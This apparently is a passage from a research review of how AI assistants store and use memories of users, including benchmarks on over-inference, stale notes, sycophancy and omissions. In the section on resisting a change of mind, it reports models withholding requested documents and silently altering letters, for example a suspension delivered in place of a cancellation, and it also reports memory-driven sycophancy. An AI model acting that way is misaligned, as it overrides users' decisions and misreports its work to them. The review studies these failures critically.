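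Both figures are approximate, because keyword searches miss requests such as "from now on, call me Sam" and can count uses of "remember" that aren't requests. But the searches would have to miss a great many requests to change the conclusion. A bigger limitation is that both audits cover only the older saved memories. Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they know, ChatGPT's data exports no longer include memory entries, which makes the newer summaries harder to audit.

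An entry that the user didn't ask for may still be accurate. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what users had said. The other 16% comes to about 330 entries, or five for each person who had any. Grounded entries can also mislead, as when an accurate record of a gift purchase is taken as evidence of the user's own taste. Users who never asked for an entry may not know there is anything to correct. When Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, it didn't always show a notice that it had updated its memory.

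Zaman and Hoque also conclude that memory turns passing symptoms into permanent traits. In one of their examples, with details changed for privacy, a question about a current illness became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Their counts support this conclusion less clearly, because symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, so ChatGPT apparently left many of them out. The symptoms it does store can stay in memory for a long time, because few people tell an assistant when a symptom has ended.

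### How much models guess from three facts

*The Personalization Mirage* measures guessing directly with a test called MirageBench. The test has 150 invented users, each of whom reveals just three facts, usually about work and a hobby or two. A model then does six tasks for each user, including choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the user's home. A separate judge model splits the replies into individual claims about the user and sorts them into four categories.

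| Category | Basis for the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The user said it | "Enjoys rock climbing", about someone who loved climbing last weekend |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step from what the user said | "Might be a night owl", about someone watching anime at 4 a.m. |
| Stereotype | What people in the user's group are supposedly like | A modern, functional apartment, for a software engineer |
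| Fabricated | Nothing | Wants to meet someone adventurous, about a climber with a cat |

The over-inference rate is the share of claims that are stereotyped or fabricated. Across 12 models and 143,616 claims, it ranged from 35% to 49%. Fabricated claims were about three times as common as stereotyped ones. A human annotator checked 400 claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

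Some of the tasks require invention, since nobody can describe a stranger's home from her job and her hobbies, so these rates don't mean that 40% of an assistant's stored notes are guesses. The rate was 58% for that task and 27% for the birthday gift. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items incorrect. The two measures aren't quite the same, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an assistant should write its notes from the user's messages and not from its own replies. Otherwise, if it invents praise for the user's leadership in a job reference and then summarizes the conversation, it can store that leadership as a fact.

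The benchmark is too lenient about accidental signals. It counts the night-owl claim as reasonable although the claim rests on a single night, and it would probably do the same for "likes jasmine tea" after one purchase. The over-inference rate therefore leaves out many cases in which a model treats one event as a lasting preference.

#### Letting a model check itself

A developer might ask the model to check its own claims before storing them. The researchers tested this by having each model sort its claims into the same four categories. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, classed only 13% of its own claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, but the judge classed 49% that way, the highest share. Kimi K2.5 classed 58% of its own claims as over-inference, and the judge 43%. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.60, so models that reported less over-inference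 tended to produce more of it. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and the true correlation could be close to zero. Even if it is, a low self-reported rate would not be evidence that a model guesses less.

The likely reason is that models apply the categories with different strictness, so comparing their self-audit scores mostly shows which model is stricter. A model's audit can still help rank its own replies. Given two random replies from the same model, one with an above-average amount of over-inference and one without, the model's audit gives the worse score to the one with more over-inference between 58% and 83% of the time, depending on the model. Self-audit can therefore help a developer decide which notes to check first, but choosing between models requires an outside judge.

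#### Guesses that accumulate

In a small pilot, the models also updated a memory of the user after each of eight messages. GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed at about 15. The five models whose memories grew fastest removed 0.4% to 5% of their entries per round. At those rates, 70% to 97% of the guesses from the first round would survive to the eighth. Two of the smallest models removed 70% to 82% per round, discarding accurate notes along with the guesses.

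The pilot had only two invented users, and its prompt told models to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them, so the growth proves little. But the researchers found no case where a model removed an entry because of a contradiction. In the second round, GPT-5.5 recorded that a user had an "urban professional lifestyle". In the seventh, the user described their first trip to a big city for fun, but the model kept the entry.

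### One purchase of jasmine tea

A flat statement such as "likes jasmine tea" can exaggerate the evidence from a single purchase. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of users like jasmine tea, and that in any month they are five times as likely to buy some as users who don't. The odds that a new user likes it start at 1 to 9. One purchase multiplies the odds by 5, to 5 to 9, which is a probability of 5/14, or about 36%, so the user still probably doesn't like it.

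If the assistant knows that the tea was a gift, and people who like jasmine tea give it no more often than anyone else, the purchase carries no information about her own taste. The probability stays at 10%. (It might rise slightly in reality, since people sometimes give what they enjoy themselves.)

| What the assistant has to go on | Probability that she likes jasmine tea |
|---|---|
| No purchase yet | 10% |
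| One purchase, known to be a gift | about 10% |
| One purchase, recipient unknown | 36% |
| Two independent purchases, recipients unknown | 74% |
| The stored line "likes jasmine tea" | treated as 100% |

The stored line also makes later evidence less useful. Suppose the assistant suggests jasmine tea three times and she declines each time. If people who like it decline half the time and others decline nine times in ten, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that she likes it by 5/9 after each refusal. Three refusals lower the probability from 36% to about 9%, but if it starts at 100%, it stays there. A language model doesn't apply Bayes' rule to its notes, but a flat statement gives it no indication that the refusals should count against the claim.

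An assistant can also count the same purchase more than once. If the note leads it to mention jasmine tea in a later chat, and it then records that jasmine tea came up again, it can mistake the repeat for new evidence. Counting one purchase three times would raise the probability from 36% to 93%.

### Storing the evidence with the claim

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, propose that an assistant should store beliefs about the user together with the reasons for them. They represent the user's preferences at interaction t as a hidden state zₜ that can change over time. The assistant sees only observations oₜ, such as purchases and remarks. After each one, its belief bₜ should be

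bₜ(zₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | zₜ) ∫ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(zₜ₋₁) dzₜ₋₁.

The integral adjusts the previous belief for changes in the user's preferences since then. The factor p(oₜ | zₜ) then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely. The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

With only two states, liking jasmine tea and not liking it, the weighting step is the calculation that gave 36%. The integral makes old evidence count less over time. If 5% of the people who like jasmine tea stop liking it each month, and enough others start liking it to keep the share at 10%, a 36% probability that a user likes it falls to about 23% after a year without new evidence.

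Lu and colleagues use the formula as a guide to what a note should contain, and their system doesn't calculate any probabilities. Instead, they trained a fairly small language model to write each belief as a line of text with four fields:

- The claim is a fact, preference or constraint, such as "rejects this brand of wine".
- The evidence field cites the messages or choices that support the claim.
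- The scope gives the situations in which it applies, such as one delivery, meals with a partner, or always.
- The status records whether the claim is active, whether a later preference has replaced it, or whether the user has asked the assistant to stop using it.

The writer starts again from the original history for each request, so mistakes in its earlier notes don't carry over. However, it can read only a limited amount. On one of the two benchmarks, Lu and colleagues gave it only the beginning of each history, so it could not see a correction that came late in a long one.

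#### Benchmark results

Lu and colleagues had two large models, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answer questions from the notes. On PersonaMem-v2, a set of 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences may change, the Qwen model scored 53.7% with HabitusMem's notes and the DeepSeek model scored 48.4%. With the best competing memory systems, they scored 48.9% and 43.8%. The Qwen model scored 56.9% when it read the whole history, but that took about 60 times as much text. On VitaBench 2.0, where the model has to complete orders and bookings, HabitusMem had the highest average score of the memory systems with both models, but the models succeeded on all four attempts at only 13% of the tasks.

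The evidence, scope and status fields account for little of the gain. When Lu and colleagues trained the writer to produce the same notes without these fields, accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 fell by only 1.3 and 1.9 points. Hiding the current request from the writer lowered accuracy by about 14 points, so most of the improvement comes from selecting notes relevant to the request. But these benchmarks don't focus on accidental signals, where the extra fields should help most.

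#### The gift test

A smaller test did include gifts. In each of ten made-up histories, the user mentions a new interest, such as jasmine tea, buys it either for herself or as a gift, and later asks what to pick up for herself. When the purchase was for herself, both models correctly recommended the same thing again in all ten cases. After a gift, the correct answer in the key was to suggest something new, which the Qwen model never did and the DeepSeek model did once.

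All ten notes recorded the gift, so the notes weren't the problem. The answer key is also questionable, because the user had already said that she'd "really gotten into jasmine tea lately". Recommending it was therefore reasonable whoever the second box was for. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't isolate the effect of the gift. Leaving out her opening remark would make the test much more informative.

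The models failed more clearly in two other parts of the test. When a preference applied only to occasions with a partner and the user asked about an evening alone, the Qwen model answered correctly in all ten cases but the DeepSeek model in only two. When users had asked the assistant to forget a preference, one model answered correctly in one case out of ten and the other in two, although every note marked the preference as retracted. Developers therefore have to test how a model uses its notes separately from whether the notes are accurate.

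### A rule for writing notes

Storing very little also has a drawback, because users then have to repeat themselves. OpenAI compares its first memory system to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The rule below is meant to keep useful information without treating incidental details as lasting traits. It draws on the evidence above, but none of these studies tested the rule as a whole.

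An assistant should store what the user says about herself and anything she asks it to remember. The note should stay close to her words and include the date and any limits she gave. "Said in May that she mostly reads crime fiction" is better than "crime fiction fan" because a later reader can see how old the statement is and what it is based on. *The Personalization Mirage* similarly recommends marking each item as stated by the user, inferred from specific evidence, or generated without evidence.

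The assistant should treat anything it infers from behaviour as tentative. Its note should record the event, such as "ordered jasmine tea once, recipient unknown", without drawing a conclusion. A second purchase on another day can strengthen the inference that the user likes jasmine tea. Twenty signals from the same evening should count roughly as one, since they may all come from someone who borrowed the account. If nothing supports the note for several months, the assistant should delete it, because the probability that the user has the preference will have drifted back towards the average for all users.

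The assistant should **ask** when the answer would change what it does next. Suppose that, in a given month, 45% of people who like jasmine tea buy it for themselves, compared with 5% of everyone else, and that 5% of each group buy it as a gift. People who like it are still five times as likely to buy it. If she says the tea was for her, the probability that she likes it rises from 36% to 50%, and if she says it was a gift, it falls to 10%. Asking about every purchase would soon become tiresome, so the best time to ask is probably when the assistant is about to rely on the note, for example when she wants help with a grocery order.

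An assistant should not store claims that appear only in its own replies, guesses based on the user's job or age, or instructions for a finished task. It should also not store sensitive inferences unless the user has chosen to allow them. Anthropic leaves out health, religion, politics and similar topics by default, and if a user turns them on, a notice appears each time Claude saves one. The assistant should not treat a known gift as evidence of the buyer's taste, but it may still be useful to store that the buyer's sister likes jasmine tea for her next birthday.

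## Testing whether stored memories override the present request

The tests by Lu and colleagues showed that an accurate note can still lead to a bad answer if the assistant applies it to a request it doesn't fit. A developer can check for this with another counterfactual comparison, between two conversations that differ only in the stored note.

### Four versions of one question

Suppose a user asks her assistant what to drink in the evening to help her sleep. A tester can ask the assistant the same question four times, each with a different memory store.

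| Memory store | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No notes | Gives sensible general suggestions |
| Relevant | "Allergic to milk" | Leaves out warm milk |
| Irrelevant | "Rides a blue bicycle" | Is much like the answer with an empty store |
| Outdated | "January: dislikes camomile. May: now enjoys camomile." | Follows the note from May |

The outdated version matters because people notice when an assistant relies on old information. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user of an AI companion complained that it still brought up a cold from weeks earlier. In another complaint, about a role-play, a character's grades had improved over two fictional years, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student. *Memadapter* (2026) scores such cases by using a judge model to check whether the answer clearly follows the newer preference. The tester should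 also try a version where only the old note is stored and the user mentions the change in her request.

The choice of question determines which failure the test can detect. An everyday question paired with an irrelevant memory tests whether the assistant applies memories where they don't belong. A factual question that touches on something the user believes tests whether the assistant agrees too readily. To catch silent omissions, the tester stores a preference for short answers and checks each reply against a list of required points. An instruction that contradicts what the user wanted before tests whether the assistant resists when the user changes their mind.

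A language model can give different answers to the same question, so comparing one answer from each version proves very little. Suppose the assistant suggests camomile in 60% of its answers with an empty store and 40% with an outdated one. With ten answers each, the standard error of the difference is about 22 points, which is larger than the difference itself. With 100 answers each, it is about 7 points, and the effect is clear. Those 100 answers should cover many questions, because repeating one question 100 times only measures the effect on that question.

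### A stored preference and the sources an assistant cites

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) is a good template for this kind of test. Hagar asked six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, and gave every model the same ten search results for each question. Three results came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones, and the tenth contained a false claim or a conspiracy theory.

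The memory store was either empty or held one of nine short notes, including a placebo note that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. Hagar ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials, and shuffled the search results between repetitions. Each answer with a note was paired with an answer without one, from the same model, to the same question, with the results in the same order. To test whether chance could explain the difference between them, he randomly swapped the "memory" and "no memory" labels within these pairs 100,000 times and checked how often the relabeled data produced a difference as large as the real one.

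A note that the user likes to read a particular publisher had the strongest effect. It increased how often an answer's first three citations included that publisher, by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 for right-leaning ones. With GPT-6 Luna, the rate for a right-leaning publisher rose from 8% to 58%. The Claude models already cited six or seven of the ten sources, so for them the note mostly moved the preferred publisher up the list.

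A note that the user is a Republican shifted the first three citations to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A note that the user is a Democrat had no significant effect compared with an empty store, and neither did notes about jobs associated with one party. The placebo had no detectable effect either, so the content of the notes mattered.

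The influence measured here isn't always a fault, since someone who likes a newspaper may be glad to see it cited. But the notes contained no request for more articles from that publisher on election questions, and a user who sees only the answer can't tell that a note changed the sources. The size of the effect may differ in commercial products, because Hagar used his own software and supplied a suitable article from the preferred publisher every time.

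### Memories applied where they do not belong

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions where some of the stored memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life. Those memories distorted the median model's answers on 53% of the questions, with rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. Swapping the memories at random between questions made failures 2 to 12 times less common, which suggests that the problem depends on particular combinations of memory and question.

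These rates are much higher than a user would see in daily life, because an automated search looked for combinations that made models fail. People then checked that the selected combinations were realistic. The benchmark also counts a question as failed if any one of three answers is bad. A model with a score of 53% could therefore give bad answers as little as 22% of the time, since 1 − 0.78³ is about 0.53. Most of these models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

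*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with and without memory, using 1,700 test cases and four ways of storing and retrieving memories. The benchmark covers irrelevant personal references, repetitive answers and excessive agreement. Adding memory lowered the scores by 26% to 61%. On questions that had nothing to do with the user, GPT-4o-mini scored nearly 100 out of 100 without memory, 78 with simple retrieval and 38 with a more elaborate memory system. A model can't bring up memories it doesn't have, so the gap between the two memory systems is more informative than the near-perfect score. The elaborate systems tended to do worse here, although two of them were better than simple retrieval at recalling facts.

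The researchers found two likely causes. The memory systems nearly always retrieved something, even when no stored note was relevant. The models then gave the retrieved notes more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. (Attention here is a number inside the model that determines how much each piece of text affects the next word.)

People are much better than language models at judging when a memory applies. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave people and four models a request and a stored preference, and asked whether the answer should ignore the preference, mention it alongside general suggestions, or follow it entirely. For example, a preference for music with a strong rhythm should not affect a request for music to fall asleep to. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose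 it 86% of the time and the models 6% to 38%, even though the prompt told the models to consider whether each memory applied. With three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people rejected all of them 75% of the time, and GPT-5 never did.

The researchers conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their figures only partly support this. Accuracy fell from 38% for DeepSeek-V3 to 28% for GPT-4.1 and 12% for GPT-5, but the smallest model tested had the lowest accuracy, at 6%.

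#### Filtering the memories

Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only the notes that met a minimum similarity to the question. Raising the minimum from 0% to 60% cut failures with irrelevant memories from 50% to zero, but it raised failures on questions that needed a memory from 20% to 97%. The strict filter had in effect switched memory off. Having a language model choose the notes worked better. Failures with irrelevant memories fell to 31%, while failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27%.

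Similarity is a poor guide because a relevant note may share no words with the question, while an irrelevant one may share several. Feng, Gan and colleagues propose asking instead why the user phrased the request as she did. Their system estimates

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory).

Suppose the stored notes about a user imply a 70% chance that she wants jasmine tea this afternoon. When she wants it, she usually asks for it by name, and she asks an open question such as "What should I drink?" only 10% of the time. When she wants something else, she asks the open question half the time. If she now asks the open question, the probability that she wants jasmine tea falls to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.15), or about 32%. A system that looks only at similarity would instead treat jasmine tea as more likely, because a question about drinks closely matches a note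 about tea.

This method raised accuracy by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of a set of known bad answers from a large commercial assistant. The second figure doesn't measure how many good answers the method would have made worse.

### Agreeing with what the user believes

An assistant can also use a memory to tell the user what she seems to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. PersistBench has 200 questions that call for an objective answer, each paired with memories of the user's beliefs or identity. The median model failed on 97.8% of them, and even the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%. The same two reservations apply to these figures, but a model that fails on 97.8% of questions under the any-of-three rule must fail on at least 72% of single answers. Without the memories, the failure rate was substantially lower.

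In OP-Bench, Hu and colleagues included questions that contained a factual mistake related to the user's profile. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting these mistakes when it had no memory, and between 38 and 44 with the four memory systems.

Hagar's audit included a note that the user distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. Across the six models, the note raised the share of answers citing the false or conspiratorial article by an average of 6.3 percentage points, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the article in 24% of its answers without the note and 54% with it, while the three OpenAI models never cited it. Some answers may have cited the article to warn the user about it rather than to endorse it.

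Instructions help to some extent. Pulipaka and colleagues used a program to repeatedly rewrite an assistant's instructions in response to the assistant's failures. The resulting instructions were to sort memories by how directly they bear on the question and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts. They struck a better balance between avoiding misuse of memories and keeping useful personalization than instructions that a model wrote after reading the scoring rules.

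### What a wish for brevity leaves out

An assistant can properly apply a remembered preference for short answers to nearly every question, but the shorter answers can leave out critical information. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with 100 everyday decisions about subjects such as health, money and safety. For each case, an answer key listed two or three critical items. In one case, the assistant's notes mention an attached garage and the user asks where to put a generator, so the critical items include the risk of carbon monoxide poisoning.

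With neutral notes, between 4% and 16% of answers left out at least one critical item. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" increased that share for all five models.

| Model | Neutral notes | With the wish for short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

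In 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers, the user had no indication that anything was missing. A fact-check wouldn't catch these omissions, because every sentence in the answer can be true. An answer can also be short without these omissions. In the generator case, one 23-word answer from Gemini still included the warning to keep the machine away from the house.

A stored wish for short answers can also lead a model to decide for the user. Twenty of the cases involved choices that depend on personal priorities, such as which type of life insurance to buy. With neutral notes, the models almost always explained the trade-off. When the notes included a wish for short answers, they picked an option instead in 3% to 38% of cases.

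The assistant may draw this kind of conclusion from a passing remark. In another version, a user organizing a garage or planning a dinner said that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. The models nearly always wrote this down, and four of the five then left out critical items more often when answering unrelated questions. But the evidence that the remark caused this is weak, because the increase compared with the same chat without the remark was clear only for DeepSeek, at 8 percentage points.

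Cahyono tried two remedies in a harder version of the test, where the notes described an anxious user who likes brevity and the user also asked the assistant to keep it simple. The first was an instruction never to leave out important information and to say so if any details were missing. Silent omissions fell to between 2% and 8%, but much of the content was still missing, and Gemini's share of incomplete answers fell only from 68% to 58%. The second had the model list the essential points before it saw the user's profile, and then write the answer. This restored more of the content in four of the five models. The second remedy seems better, because a user who learns that something is missing still has to work out what to ask.

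Two judge models graded the answers, and the study counted an item as missing only if both agreed. A language model wrote the cases, and another model and one person checked them, so the rates are best used to compare conditions and models.

### Resisting a change of mind

An assistant can also act on what a user used to want instead of what she wants now. *When History Overrides Intent*, by Wei Yang, examines this using public reports, tests of models and an experiment with people.

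The 118 reports come from sites such as Reddit, Hacker News and Xiaohongshu. One user asked for a last image prompt, and the assistant refused, listing the day's earlier "final" attempts and calling them procrastination. A programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant not to write complete code. When he later asked for a complete class, the assistant declined, and he was delighted. Unlike the first user, he had asked for the rule. Because Yang searched for complaints of this kind, the reports show that the problem occurs but not how often.

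#### Six models and a reversed decision

For the model tests, a simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing the removal of a senior employee, Alex. The executive defended the decision in some conversations, wavered in some, and came to regret it in others. He then asked for a document that went against the conversation, such as a letter offering Alex the job back after he had defended the removal. Each model had 45 such conversations.

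| Model | Documents delivered, out of 45 | Delivered documents with changes nobody requested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 9 |

When five of these models got the same requests with no earlier conversation, they delivered all 130 documents, so the earlier conversation caused the resistance. Claude usually withheld the letter until the user explained himself, rather than refusing outright. DeepSeek nearly always wrote the letter, but often added apologies or self-blame.

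A second scenario produced more serious changes. A founder discussed taking a company public for ten turns, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses contained an email stating that decision. In 45 cases the model did not provide the email, and in 36 it wrote one that announced a pause or delay instead. GPT-5.4 did this in 13 of its 15 conversations.

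Some of this resistance may be reasonable, since the users reversed important decisions without giving a reason, and a good human assistant might well ask why. But an assistant can raise a concern and still supply the letter. When the user explicitly asked for an opinion, 268 of 270 responses gave one based on the earlier conversation, including those from models that had already delivered the document as requested. A developer can therefore have an assistant that both remembers earlier conversations and follows instructions.

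#### What people do with an altered letter

Yang then tested how 360 people respond when an assistant behaves this way. The researchers scripted everything the assistant wrote instead of using an AI model. Participants imagined investing $10,000 in a startup and worked with the assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. In the scenario, a major backer then pulled out. All participants chose to withdraw and asked for a letter cancelling their investment.

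Of the 60 people whose assistant complied, 53 sent the cancellation. Another 60 received a letter that only suspended the investment, and nothing pointed out the change. In this group, 45 people (75.0%) sent the altered letter, 7 got it corrected and sent a cancellation, and 8 sent nothing. People in this group rated the assistant as no more likely to have questioned their decision or tried to change their mind than people in the first group did.

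Of the 45 people, 34 said afterwards that they preferred the suspension and 11 said they wanted to cancel, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of people were tricked. Some of the 34 may have noticed the change and liked it, and others may have adjusted their view to fit what they had sent. Many participants also weren't firmly committed to cancelling, since 43% of those with a compliant assistant preferred a suspension too. The money was imaginary, and people could only approve the letter, request changes or hold it.

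When the assistant openly questioned the decision or asked permission to give its view, between 47% and 61% of people sent a letter, compared with 88% when it complied. All of these letters were faithful cancellations. People in these groups had to repeat their request before they saw a draft, so the extra step may explain part of the drop. Mentioning the shared history made no detectable difference compared with questioning the decision in general terms.

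The main lesson for testers is to compare the finished document with the instruction, because task completion rates were almost the same for the altered letter (87%) and the faithful one (88%). However, both the model tests and the experiment used conversation history, and Yang says the findings may not apply to notes kept between conversations.

### Early assumptions within one conversation

An assistant can get stuck on an early mistake even without a memory store, because it rereads its earlier replies before writing each new one. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a boy wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model given all of this at once can work out that he needs five hours. If the melting is mentioned last, the model may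 already have answered three hours and has to abandon that answer.

In over 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, on six kinds of task including programming, arithmetic and summarizing documents, performance was on average 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces over multiple messages. Giving the models the same pieces in a single message lowered performance by only about 5%, so the change in wording wasn't the main cause. The drop occurred even when the information was split over just two messages.

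Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best results fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on that first attempt. This looks like a plain case of path dependence, since the user provides the same information each time.

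Newer models are somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on later models and found an average drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks with five models and found losses ranging from 14 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for the small open model Qwen3-14B.

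They also tested how much the assistant's own replies contribute to the loss. They took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering roughly a seventh of the loss. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change corrected 51% of the failures but caused 15% of the successes to fail. It helped a lot on tasks that involved issuing commands to other software but hurt performance in programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful drafts.

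Next, they replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, changing at least one reply improved the result. Because they tried about six replies per conversation and models vary from run to run, some improvements were bound to happen by chance. But in a check on 40 conversations, replacing a reply still raised the score by 8.5 points more than rerunning the conversation unchanged. Early replies mattered only slightly more than later ones (the correlation between position and effect was −0.14). A bad reply can therefore make a conversation go badly at almost any point, not only at the start.

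Users often change their minds partway through a conversation. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compares single messages that contain the final version of a request with conversations in which the user clarifies, rejects or revises the request. Models performed worse in the conversations, and the loss could persist or grow as the conversations got longer.

Repeating the user's requirements helps. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with the full instruction and 59 when the information came in pieces over several messages. Restating everything in a final message raised the lower score to 77, and repeating all the earlier pieces in every message raised it to 65. Laban's team recommends that a user who notices a conversation has gone wrong ask for a summary of her requests and start a new chat with it. Training may work better. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec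 (2026) trained small open models to answer a conversation as they would answer the complete instruction, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

### Useful memories left unused

All the tests so far reward an assistant for not using stored memories, and one that ignored its memory entirely would do well on most of them. GPT-4o had one of the lowest failure rates with irrelevant memories in PersistBench, at 13%, but it failed to make full use of helpful memories on 53% of the questions that needed them. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rates were 18% and 2%, so a model can do fairly well on both. Developers should always report the two figures together.

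A model can also have the opposite problem from the one in OP-Bench, recalling a preference but not acting on it. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences. For each preference, they asked a direct question, such as whether the user has any seasonal allergies, and separately made a request where the answer should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. The best system acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16% when given the whole history, and adding a memory system that extracts individual facts raised this to 55%. Memory systems can therefore make a model more likely to act on a user's preferences.

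The systems were least likely to act on preferences related to health and therapy, where mistakes can do the most harm. But the test may exaggerate the failures. An answer passed only if it suited the preference better than one written without memory, so it could fail when general advice was already suitable.

Separately, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people like answers that use their stored memories. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model had written one answer in each pair with the person's own memories and the other without them.

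| Instruction to the model | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use memories where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

The model affected people's preferences more than the instruction did. With the middle instruction, people preferred the answers with memory from Claude Opus 5 (48% to 37%) and GPT-5.2 (44% to 35%), but not those from Gemini 3.1 Pro (31% to 60%). The comparisons used the questions where memory changed the answer most, so "no preference" would probably be more common across all questions. Ten participants repeated some of the comparisons three days later and chose the same side only 68% of the time.

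Automatic judges chose the answers generated with memory substantially more often than the participants did. Even when participants strongly preferred one answer, a language model judge picked the same one only 60% of the time. Most of the benchmarks above rely on such judges. They are probably reliable for narrow questions, such as whether an answer mentions carbon monoxide, but a developer who wants to know whether memory improves the answers should ask the users whose memories are stored.

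## Correcting a profile that has settled wrongly

Better rules for using stored notes don't help much if the notes are wrong. Suppose the bookshop has treated its crime reader as a dinosaur enthusiast for a year. The mistake may now be in her purchase record, clicks and newsletter subscription. The shop has to notice the error, find where it persists, correct it there, and check that it doesn't come back.

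### Noticing the error

The shop can't rely on complaints, since the users in Kaneko and colleagues' tests often left wrong details uncorrected. It does better to compare the profile's predictions with what the customer finds for herself. Suppose the profile gives crime fiction 20% of her interest, but 8 of the last 10 books she found by searching were crime novels. If 20% were right, the chance of that would be less than 1 in 10,000. People search for what the page doesn't show them, so the mismatch shows that she wants crime fiction, but it doesn't show that she dislikes dinosaurs.

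An assistant has a harder task, because new evidence often doesn't mention the old note. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user asks for gear for cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers tested each system in three ways. They asked directly whether the old note still held, made a request that took it for granted (such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day), and made an ordinary request, such as planning this week's commute.

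| System | Recognized the change when asked | Rejected the outdated assumption | Applied the change to an ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% |

CUPMEM is a memory system that labels old notes as new evidence arrives. Without it, even the best model accepted most requests that assumed something outdated. Newer models may do better, but a developer who tests only with direct questions could miss most of these failures.

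Storing new evidence isn't enough to correct a profile. When new evidence reached LightMem, a memory system, it recalled three entries for comparison, and these included the outdated note in 60.5% of cases. LightMem marked only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update.

Some of the scenarios require too much inference. In one example, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. Chao and colleagues treat this as evidence that the user has moved, but the user might be on holiday. An assistant that rewrote its notes on such evidence would replace an old belief with a guess, so it would do better to mark the note as doubtful and ask the user.

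### Finding where the error persists

The shop can find the source of its error by recalculating the customer's page from edited copies of her record. It first leaves out the dinosaur purchase. If crime fiction then fills the page, the purchase was the whole problem. If the page barely changes, the shop also leaves out every click that began with a recommendation, keeping the books she found by searching. If the dinosaur books disappear only then, the error had spread into the clicks that its recommendations produced. Finally, the shop can show her equal numbers of crime novels and dinosaur books. If she keeps choosing dinosaurs, she may have come to like them, and there may be nothing to correct.

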